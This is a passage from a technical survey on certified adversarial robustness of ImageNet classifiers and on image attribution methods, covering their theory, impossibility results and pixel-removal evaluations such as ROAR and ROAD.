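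Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71.1% without training any models. They used an existing diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an existing classifier labelled it, an approach called denoised smoothing. DiffPure also adds and removes noise but lacks a proof of robustness, which denoised smoothing gets from the vote over 10,000 copies. The denoiser estimates the clean picture in a single step instead of refining it over many. This estimate is blurry but mostly faithful, while the usual many-step process produces sharper pictures with invented details that can change the category.

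Part of the improvement came from a better classifier, which was trained on extra data and had 88.6% clean accuracy. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with a smaller classifier that had 81.35% clean accuracy. They got a certified accuracy of only 61.0% at a radius of 0.5.

Their own method trains a single network to classify clean and noisy versions of a picture consistently, so it needs no separate denoiser. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) instead sets the noise level separately for each photograph. A second smoothed network predicts this level, and the prediction is certified to stay the same under small changes to the photograph, since the proof would otherwise fail.

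| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | Lei and colleagues |
| Adversarial training added (2019) | 56% | 43% | 37% | 27% | Lei and colleagues |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Consistent answers (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | Lei and colleagues |
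| Noise level chosen per image (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | Sun and colleagues |
| Lipschitz network (2026) | – | 22.4% | – | – | Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt* |

The two 2025 methods did not beat the diffusion denoiser at 0.5 or 1.0. Lei and colleagues' method scored higher at 1.5 and 2.0, but the differences are within the margin of error for their sample of 500 photographs and Carlini and colleagues' sample of 1,000.

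The diffusion row gives the best result from three noise levels at each radius, so no single classifier achieves all its figures. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 71.1% at radius 0.5 but zero at 1.0, while with σ = 1.0 it is 50.0% at 0.5 and 29.5% at 2.0. Sun and colleagues' method chooses the noise level per image to avoid this trade-off, but it did not beat a fixed level on ImageNet. In their own tests, the diffusion method scored higher than theirs at every radius up to 1.5 with σ = 0.5, and at 2.0 with σ = 1.0.

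One older result is higher than any in the table at a radius of 1.5. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported 53.0%, but Lei and colleagues got at most 28.2% when they ran the method themselves. The difference may be because the original work combined denoising with robustly trained classifiers, while the re-run used a classifier fine-tuned on noisy images.

### Certificates without sampling

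The Lipschitz network in the table can be certified without noise or a vote, and the certificate has no failure probability. If the top category's lead over every other category can change by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, the predicted category cannot change within a radius of lead/K. For example, a lead of 2 with K = 4 gives a radius of 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, notes that a certificate takes only one pass through the network once K is known.

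Finding a small enough K is difficult. Multiplying the bounds for the individual layers gives a valid K, but 50 layers that can each stretch distances by a factor of 1.5 give a bound of over 600 million. Hu and colleagues therefore built a network from operations that never increase distances, mainly orthogonal matrices, which act like rotations and reflections. They made training efficient enough for a network with two billion weights.

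At a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the Lipschitz network had 41.2% certified accuracy and 57.0% clean accuracy. A version trained for a radius of 1.0 had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The certified figure was eight points above the previous best for a Lipschitz network at that radius, but less than half of what the diffusion denoiser achieved. The networks were still improving with size, so this gap may narrow.

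### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are not comparable

The diffusion denoiser's 71.1% certified accuracy looks the same as AdvXL's 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But they concern very different sets of changes. If all 150,528 colour values change by the same amount a, the ℓ2 norm of the change is

a × √150,528 ≈ 388a

If every colour value changes by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore allows a change of only 0.33/255 in each, a twelfth of the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. To cover every attack within that budget, the radius would have to be about 6.1, the ℓ2 norm of a 4/255 shift in every value.

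The ℓ2 region also contains changes outside the ℓ∞ region, such as changing one colour value by half its full range. Neither region contains the other, and accuracy for one cannot be converted into accuracy for the other.

A radius of 6.1 is far beyond current certificates. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation (σ) of at least 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the best method certified 23.4% of photographs at a radius of 3.0.

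A different kind of noise would not solve this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness at radius ε for every possible base classifier must grow in proportion to ε√d on almost all pixels, where d is the number of values in the image. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that methods using only the probability of a correct answer under noise cannot certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of the order of 1/√d or more. For ImageNet, 1/√d is 0.66/255, though the theorem gives the limit only up to a constant factor. Gaussian noise already achieves the best possible dependence on d.

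Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Averaging each block of four by four pixels turns a picture 224 pixels wide into one 56 pixels wide with a quarter of the noise. This eases the limit, but noise of 1.6 would still be 0.4 after averaging, and the picture would have lost most of its fine detail.

These theorems limit what one method of proof can certify, but they do not show that classifiers must fail at 4/255. Methods that use more information about the base classifier than its predictions on noisy inputs might certify more robustness. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses the certification process with that aim.

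### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, whether or not it is right. If a classifier answers "pier" for the suspension bridge that ImageNet mislabels as a pier, smoothing can certify that answer, and the photograph then counts towards certified accuracy. A classifier that always answers "goldfish" is certifiably stable at every radius, though its accuracy on ImageNet is 0.1%. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends reporting certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. The average certified radius, another common metric, is even easier to inflate. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average certified radius.

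Ordinary changes can also fall far outside the certified region. Brightening a whole photograph by 2/255, which few people would notice, has an ℓ2 norm of 3.0. The classifier may well withstand this, but for most photographs the certificate does not guarantee it. The same is true of rotating the photograph or covering part of it.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact voting procedure. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies because the network is unsure about them, and 90% of the remaining copies get the same answer. Putting p = 0.9 into the formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. But only 9% of all the copies were kept and got that answer, and up to 1% were kept and got another. Using these figures in the two-category formula gives a valid radius of 0.25. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) found that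 labels did change inside radii computed the first way for a published filter of this kind.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph on one 2018 graphics card. On newer hardware, Lei and colleagues measured 101 seconds for their best network and almost four minutes for the diffusion denoiser, even though it used a tenth as many copies. *DensePure* (2022), which denoises each copy in several steps and takes a vote over repeated runs, took over 52 minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as approximately linear near the photograph. This is much faster, but the resulting radius depends on the approximation's accuracy.

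Getting an answer without a radius takes fewer copies. With 100 copies, the 2019 classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph and was 65% accurate, but it abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions by making a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the top two answers almost tied. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same, but the procedure will often abstain because the sample doesn't show clearly which answer is ahead.

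## How attribution methods work and what theory says of them

An attribution method gives each pixel or region i of a photograph x a credit φᵢ towards f(x), the score for one category. Different methods define credit differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution maps to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as a missing pixel. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

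### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, φᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|, shows which pixels would move the score most if they changed very slightly. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that scores inputs by their gradients gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output. Flat regions like this also defeat projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient, when a defence masks its gradients.

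A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel value. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, this product is exactly what each pixel adds to the score.

Gradient maps of ordinary classifiers tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the photograph with random noise added:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + ηₖ)/∂xᵢ, with ηₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of a class score over noisy copies of a picture. With many copies, this average approaches the gradient of the mean score over noisy pictures. SmoothGrad therefore explains a smoothed version of the classifier, much as randomised smoothing certifies one. More noise usually gives a cleaner map, but the smoothed function is then further from the original classifier.

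### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gets past flat regions by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, usually a black image, and fades in the photograph along a straight line:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%. The credits should add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in score between photograph and baseline, so users can check the calculation by summing them. The method divides this difference among the pixels on the assumption that they all fade in together.

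For f = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), with baseline (0, 0), the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives x₁ a credit of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and multiplying by the change in x₂, which is 3, gives x₂ a credit of 3 as well.

With baseline (1, 0), x₁ changes only from 1 to 2, so its credit is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, while the credit for x₂ is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The function is zero at both baselines, so the credits add up to 6 both times, and checking the total does not reveal which division is right. With baseline (2, 0), x₁ would get no credit and x₂ would get all 6, although the function depends on x₁ as before.

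### Dark objects and the choice of baseline

When the baseline is black, a black pixel gets no credit, whatever the classifier does with it, because the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. For example, black swans are an ImageNet category, and in a picture of one on bright water, the plumage gets almost no credit even if the classifier relies on it. The credit has to go to lighter pixels. A white baseline has the same effect on white objects.

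Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough. For example, if someone altered a photograph of a microscope so that it scored zero for "elephant" and used it as the baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant, the map would contain traces of the altered microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black to random noise partly because black may give cleaner-looking edges, which is an argument about plausibility.

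Other researchers have tried curved paths, often produced by generative models, to avoid the unnaturally dark images on the straight path from a black image to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods usually change the baseline as well as the path. If the endpoints stay fixed, a new path can only move credit between pixels, and it has no effect if the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels. A new baseline can also change the total credit.

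Kavak and Wachinger instead draw straight lines to the input from several random-noise images and average the results. In their pixel-removal tests, this did better than the generative paths. Because they clip the noise to the valid range of pixel values, a black pixel matches the baseline in about 16% of the draws and gets no credit from those, but it gets some from the rest. Averaging makes the map less dependent on any one baseline, but it doesn't show that noise is the right baseline for a photograph.

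### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer of a network instead of the pixels. In a ResNet-50, this layer produces 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, and each grid A⁽ᵏ⁾ records where in the photograph the network has detected some learned pattern. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the score over each grid, which gives the pattern a weight:

wₖ = (1/49) Σᵤᵥ ∂f/∂A⁽ᵏ⁾ᵤᵥ

It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

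φᵤᵥ = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ A⁽ᵏ⁾ᵤᵥ)

The resulting 7 by 7 map shows where the layer contains patterns that favour the category. Software enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to separate a fish from the fingers around it. Each cell can also depend on pixels far outside its square, so a bright cell does not prove that the evidence lies in that square.

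### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* introduced, covers a region R with a grey square and records the drop in the score:

φ_R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

The program slides the grey square across the photograph to build a map. Each value accurately measures only how much the score falls when the square covers that spot. However, if a picture contains two dogs and either is enough for the classifier, covering one changes the score little, so both may get almost no credit. A grey square is also unlike anything in the training photographs, so some of the drop may be a reaction to the square itself rather than to the loss of what it covers.

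RISE covers many regions at once:

1. Make a coarse grid, for example 7 by 7, and switch each cell on or off at random.
2. Enlarge the grid into a mask M with soft edges, and multiply the photograph by it, so that the hidden parts turn black.
3. Record the classifier's probability for the category.
4. Repeat with several thousand masks, and average the probabilities with pixel i's visibility in each mask as the weight.

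φᵢ = Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) Mₖ(i) / (N × E[M])

Here N is the number of masks and E[M] is the average visibility of a pixel. Pixel i's credit is roughly the average probability in the trials where it was visible. A pixel that the classifier ignores therefore gets the overall average instead of zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful. Like occlusion, RISE needs no gradients or access to the network's weights.

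### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP approximate the classifier with a sum. They usually divide the photograph into regions of similar colour and let zⱼ be 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The approximation is

g(z) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ

and the weights wⱼ become the map. LIME hides random sets of regions, records the classifier's output for each resulting picture, and fits the weights by least squares. Pictures closer to the original count for more. The map shows which regions matter in the simple model that best imitates the classifier on these partly hidden pictures, and the answer depends on how LIME chooses and weights them.

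SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Imagine revealing the regions one at a time in random order. The credit of region j is the average rise in the score when it appears, over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other regions, d is the number of regions, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S are visible. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network. In practice, programs use far fewer regions and estimate the values from a sample. KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, fits a sum as LIME does, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

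The formula does not specify what should replace a hidden region. If the region is a dog's head, one version of SHAP fills it with content from other photographs, whether or not that content matches the visible body. Another uses only content that could match the body, usually another dog's head. The score then hardly drops, so the head may get little credit. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only if the features are independent, and regions of a photograph never are.

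Applying the methods to f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) shows how much their attributions differ. The comparison excludes Grad-CAM because this function has no internal layer.

| Method | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 6 | 6 |
| RISE, each input visible half the time | 3 | 3 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 3 | 3 |
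| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, baseline (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 |

All the rows are correct. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, and a tiny increase in x₁ raises the output by 3 times that amount. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree here but not in general. They differ, for example, on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs. At the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while SHAP gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

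### The case for axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experiment. When they deleted highly ranked pixels and the score fell, the cause might have been the strangeness of the damaged picture. Counting how much credit falls inside a box around the object assumes that the classifier ignores the surroundings. Each test mixed up faults of the altered data, the classifier and the attribution method. They therefore asked what properties any reasonable method should have:

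- *Completeness.* The credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the map accounts for the whole difference in score.
- *Sensitivity.* If the photograph and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature receives some credit. A companion rule, often called "dummy", gives zero to any feature that the function ignores.
- *Linearity.* If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote.
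- *Symmetry.* Two features that play the same part in the function, and have equal values in both photograph and baseline, get equal credit.
- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same maps, however they compute it.

Completeness implies the main part of sensitivity, because if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole change in score. The plain gradient fails both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance. Grad-CAM does not in general, because it depends on an internal layer, and two networks can produce the same outputs with different internal layers.

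Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. SHAP with a fixed baseline, which averages over many paths, also satisfies all the axioms but can give a different map. The axioms do not determine which baseline to use.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for a smooth function, any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity gives

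φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder

where x₀ can be any point and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If f is a weighted sum, the remainder is zero and all such methods reduce to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of that simple method, such as a tendency to highlight edges whatever the classifier does, may carry over to the others. But their limit on the remainder grows with the number of inputs and with the curvature of f. With 150,528 inputs, it is too loose to show that the maps of an ImageNet classifier are actually similar.

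The axioms also concern only the function the model computes, not how its inputs relate to what is in the picture. Suppose x₁ measures a fish plus the glare on the water, x₂ measures only the glare, and the model computes x₁ − x₂. The glare is unrelated to the fish, but the model needs x₂ to cancel the glare in x₁. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to such "suppressor" variables. These attributions correctly reflect what the model uses, but they mislead a user who wants to know which parts of the picture are evidence of a fish.

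### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) that methods satisfying the completeness and linearity axioms, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting what a classifier will do.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. The attribution method is complete and linear. The model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. The user wants to infer how the model behaves on inputs near x from the attribution at x alone.

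One pixel is enough to show the idea. Suppose its brightness is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline, and consider three possible models:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 (photograph) | 0.6 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Score, model B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Score, model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under completeness, the credit depends only on the scores at 0 and 0.5, so it is 1 in all three cases. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's score, lowers B's and doesn't change C's.

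Suppose a user who sees a credit of 1 concludes, with probability q, that brightening the pixel will raise the score. The user is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q, so the two success rates add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the map and tossed a coin. The argument extends to many pixels through functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. For these functions, linearity, completeness and the dummy rule together determine each pixel's credit, which is fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ). If the baseline is a set of images, the average of fⱼ over the set replaces fⱼ(x′ⱼ), and a suitable choice of function can again produce the same credit for opposite behaviour.

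Unless the user knows more about the model, the theorem rules out two popular uses of attribution: recourse (telling people what to change to get a different answer) and detecting spurious features. An attribution method can give high credit to the water in a picture of a tench even when changing the water would not affect the score, as model C shows. It can also give low credit to water that the classifier uses, because the score can rise and fall again between the baseline and the photograph.

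The theorem shows that users can conclude little from a method meeting the requirements of completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The plain gradient is not complete, so this theorem does not cover it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar result for gradients. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction itself does. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient at one point is uninformative, because the function can bend arbitrarily sharply just beyond that point. Their proofs are for tabular data, and they leave the consequences for images to future work.

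Other negative results depend on different assumptions:

- *Correlated features.* *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a single ranking of the pair cannot be right for both. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.
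- *Very simple functions.* *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that crediting features one at a time can fail even for simple functions if some of the features are correlated. It also proves that crediting groups of features can succeed.
- *Logical rules.* Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that for any number of features there are yes-or-no functions whose Shapley values mislead about which features matter. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) changes the definition of SHAP to avoid all the known cases.

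### What defenders reply

Christoph Molnar, who wrote a book on SHAP, argues in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* that a method can be worth using even if someone can construct a case where it misleads. He compares such methods to a toaster, which is useful even though it can electrocute someone who pokes it with a spoon. In his experience, different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model. He describes his examples as anecdotal, and his general defence does not address the theorem.

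He also shows that on additive models, plotting a feature's SHAP values against its values for many data points traces out the function fⱼ, as expected. This is compatible with the theorem, whose proof can use the same kind of model, because one explanation gives only a single point on the curve of fⱼ. Many explanations reveal its shape, provided the curve has no unexpected changes between the points. Günther and colleagues prove that without some such condition, no finite number of explanations is enough.

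A stronger reply is that trained classifiers are not arbitrary functions. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are small. If the gradient has length 10 and the curvature is at most 4, for instance, a step of 0.5 in the direction of the gradient must raise the score by at least

10 × 0.5 − ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 4.5

This reply is weak for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, because adversarial examples show that changing a photograph's pixel values by at most 4/255 can completely change their answers. It is better suited to adversarially trained classifiers, whose gradient maps people often find easier to interpret, as Günther and colleagues note. But nobody has a useful limit on the curvature of a large ImageNet network, so the guarantee remains theoretical. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their image experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST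 (small pictures of clothing), so their results do not show how often the worst case arises on ImageNet.

### What direct queries can recover

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether a classifier needs the hands in a picture of a tench, an experimenter can replace them in many different ways and record the answers. If at least a share q of the possible replacements changes the answer, the chance that n random ones all miss the effect is at most

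(1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1%, 300 trials miss it less than 5% of the time.

SHAP can also support a firm conclusion if users compute it differently. Many users average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is low. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the data lie on a ring and one feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, although the function depends on that feature. This happens because SHAP also evaluates the function away from the ring, and its values there cancel out the feature's effect. The paper proves that the practice becomes safe if users first shuffle each feature separately across the dataset. With ImageNet pixels as the features, shuffling would build each picture from the pixels of thousands of different photographs,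 and a classifier's behaviour on such noise is of little interest.

Random queries will miss adversarial changes, because the probability q of finding one is so close to zero that no practical number of trials would be enough. Direct queries can therefore show how a classifier usually responds when the hands change, but they cannot prove that no change to the hands would alter its output.

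## Experiments that remove the pixels a map ranks highest

If an attribution map is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should change the classifier's output more than removing the same number of other pixels. Most automatic tests of attribution methods are based on this idea. They differ mainly in what replaces the removed pixels and in whether the classifier is retrained on the altered images.

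### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the two best-known versions in 2018, along with RISE. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define them formally. Deletion replaces the k highest-ranked pixels of a photograph x with those of a blank reference image, which may be black, grey or a blurred copy of x. The score is the average probability p of the explained category as k goes from 1 to the number of pixels N:

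deletion = (1/N) Σₖ p(x with its top k pixels replaced)

If the map is good, the probability falls early, so a low score is better. Insertion starts from the reference image and adds the photograph's pixels in the same order. With a good map, the probability then rises early, so a high score is better.

In practice, programs replace many pixels per step and compute the area under the resulting curve. Suppose two maps of the same photograph give these probabilities:

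| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |

With straight lines between the points, the area for map A is

0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.31

and map A wins. Only the order of the pixels matters, so a map can score well even if its credits are badly out of proportion. The scores are also no use for comparing classifiers, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, because they depend on how confident each classifier is. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten would change the whole curve without changing any of its answers.

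### The trouble with half-erased photographs

A photograph with half its pixels painted grey looks unlike the training images. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a fall in the predicted probability may therefore occur because the picture is unusual, rather than because information was lost.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. This reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the category was still there, but the first network could not use it because it had never seen such pictures.

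Removing the pixels a map ranks highest damages a photograph differently depending on the map. A speckled gradient map leads to tiny holes all over the picture, while Grad-CAM leads to the loss of a few smooth areas. A classifier may react quite differently to these two kinds of damage, so their effects may not cancel out when the maps are compared.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

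1. Compute an attribution map for every training and validation photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each photograph with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered validation set. The lower it is, the better the map.

One experiment used 180 altered copies of ImageNet, one for each combination of 18 ways of ranking pixels, five levels of removal, and two tests. The first test removes the top-ranked pixels, and the second keeps them and removes the rest. Five ResNet-50s were trained on each copy, or 900 in all.

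The table shows results for some of the rankings. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals during the backward pass. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared gradients.

| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) |
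|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |

In the removal test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than both a random ranking and a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier (65.9%). Hooker and colleagues regard the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad as important progress.

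The second column casts doubt on that conclusion. The new networks receive a tenth of each photograph's pixels in both tests, yet the two tests put the six rankings in exactly opposite orders. Integrated Gradients looks poor at finding pixels whose removal lowers accuracy but good at finding pixels that are enough for classification. This is probably because scattered pixels preserve the picture, whether they were ranked highest or lowest. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appear to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove more scattered pixels.

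Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of shape directly. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, erasing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while erasing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. Neither choice used any information about a classifier. They then blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own maps brought them level with the best methods. None of these experiments used ImageNet, but the opposite orders in the table suggest that the bias exists there too.

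Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the accuracy comes from new networks that may rely on different evidence from the classifier the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR mainly measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Suppose a classifier recognises tench by the fish alone, and a map correctly marks the fish. Once the fish is removed, new networks can learn to recognise tench by the anglers' hands, so accuracy barely falls and the correct map gets a bad score.

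Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an artificial example that has the same difficulty. Their data have 16 features with some shared noise, and only four of the features carry information about the label. They remove the other 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model drops quickly, which makes this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy holds until the informative features start to go. However, the original model uses the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, like the glare on the water in the earlier example of suppressor variables. The test without retraining detects this dependence. ROAR correctly shows which features carry information about the label, but it misses the model's use of the other 12, which a test of faithfulness should detect.

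### Hiding the shape of the hole

The shape of the removed area can reveal the category. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the side where the object was. A retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the hole, so the good map gets a bad score.

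One study measured how much information the shapes of the selected regions carry by training a network on masks, which show which pixels a map selected but not the photograph itself. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one explanation method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The ROAD ("remove and debias") test makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

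To test whether the new fill helps, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a uniform fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two results was −0.01, which means almost no agreement. With the new fill, it was 0.61. When the most important pixels were removed first, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked last of four related methods with the uniform fill and first with the new one.

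The new fill also makes retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings of explanation methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order in which pixels were removed. Skipping retraining cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

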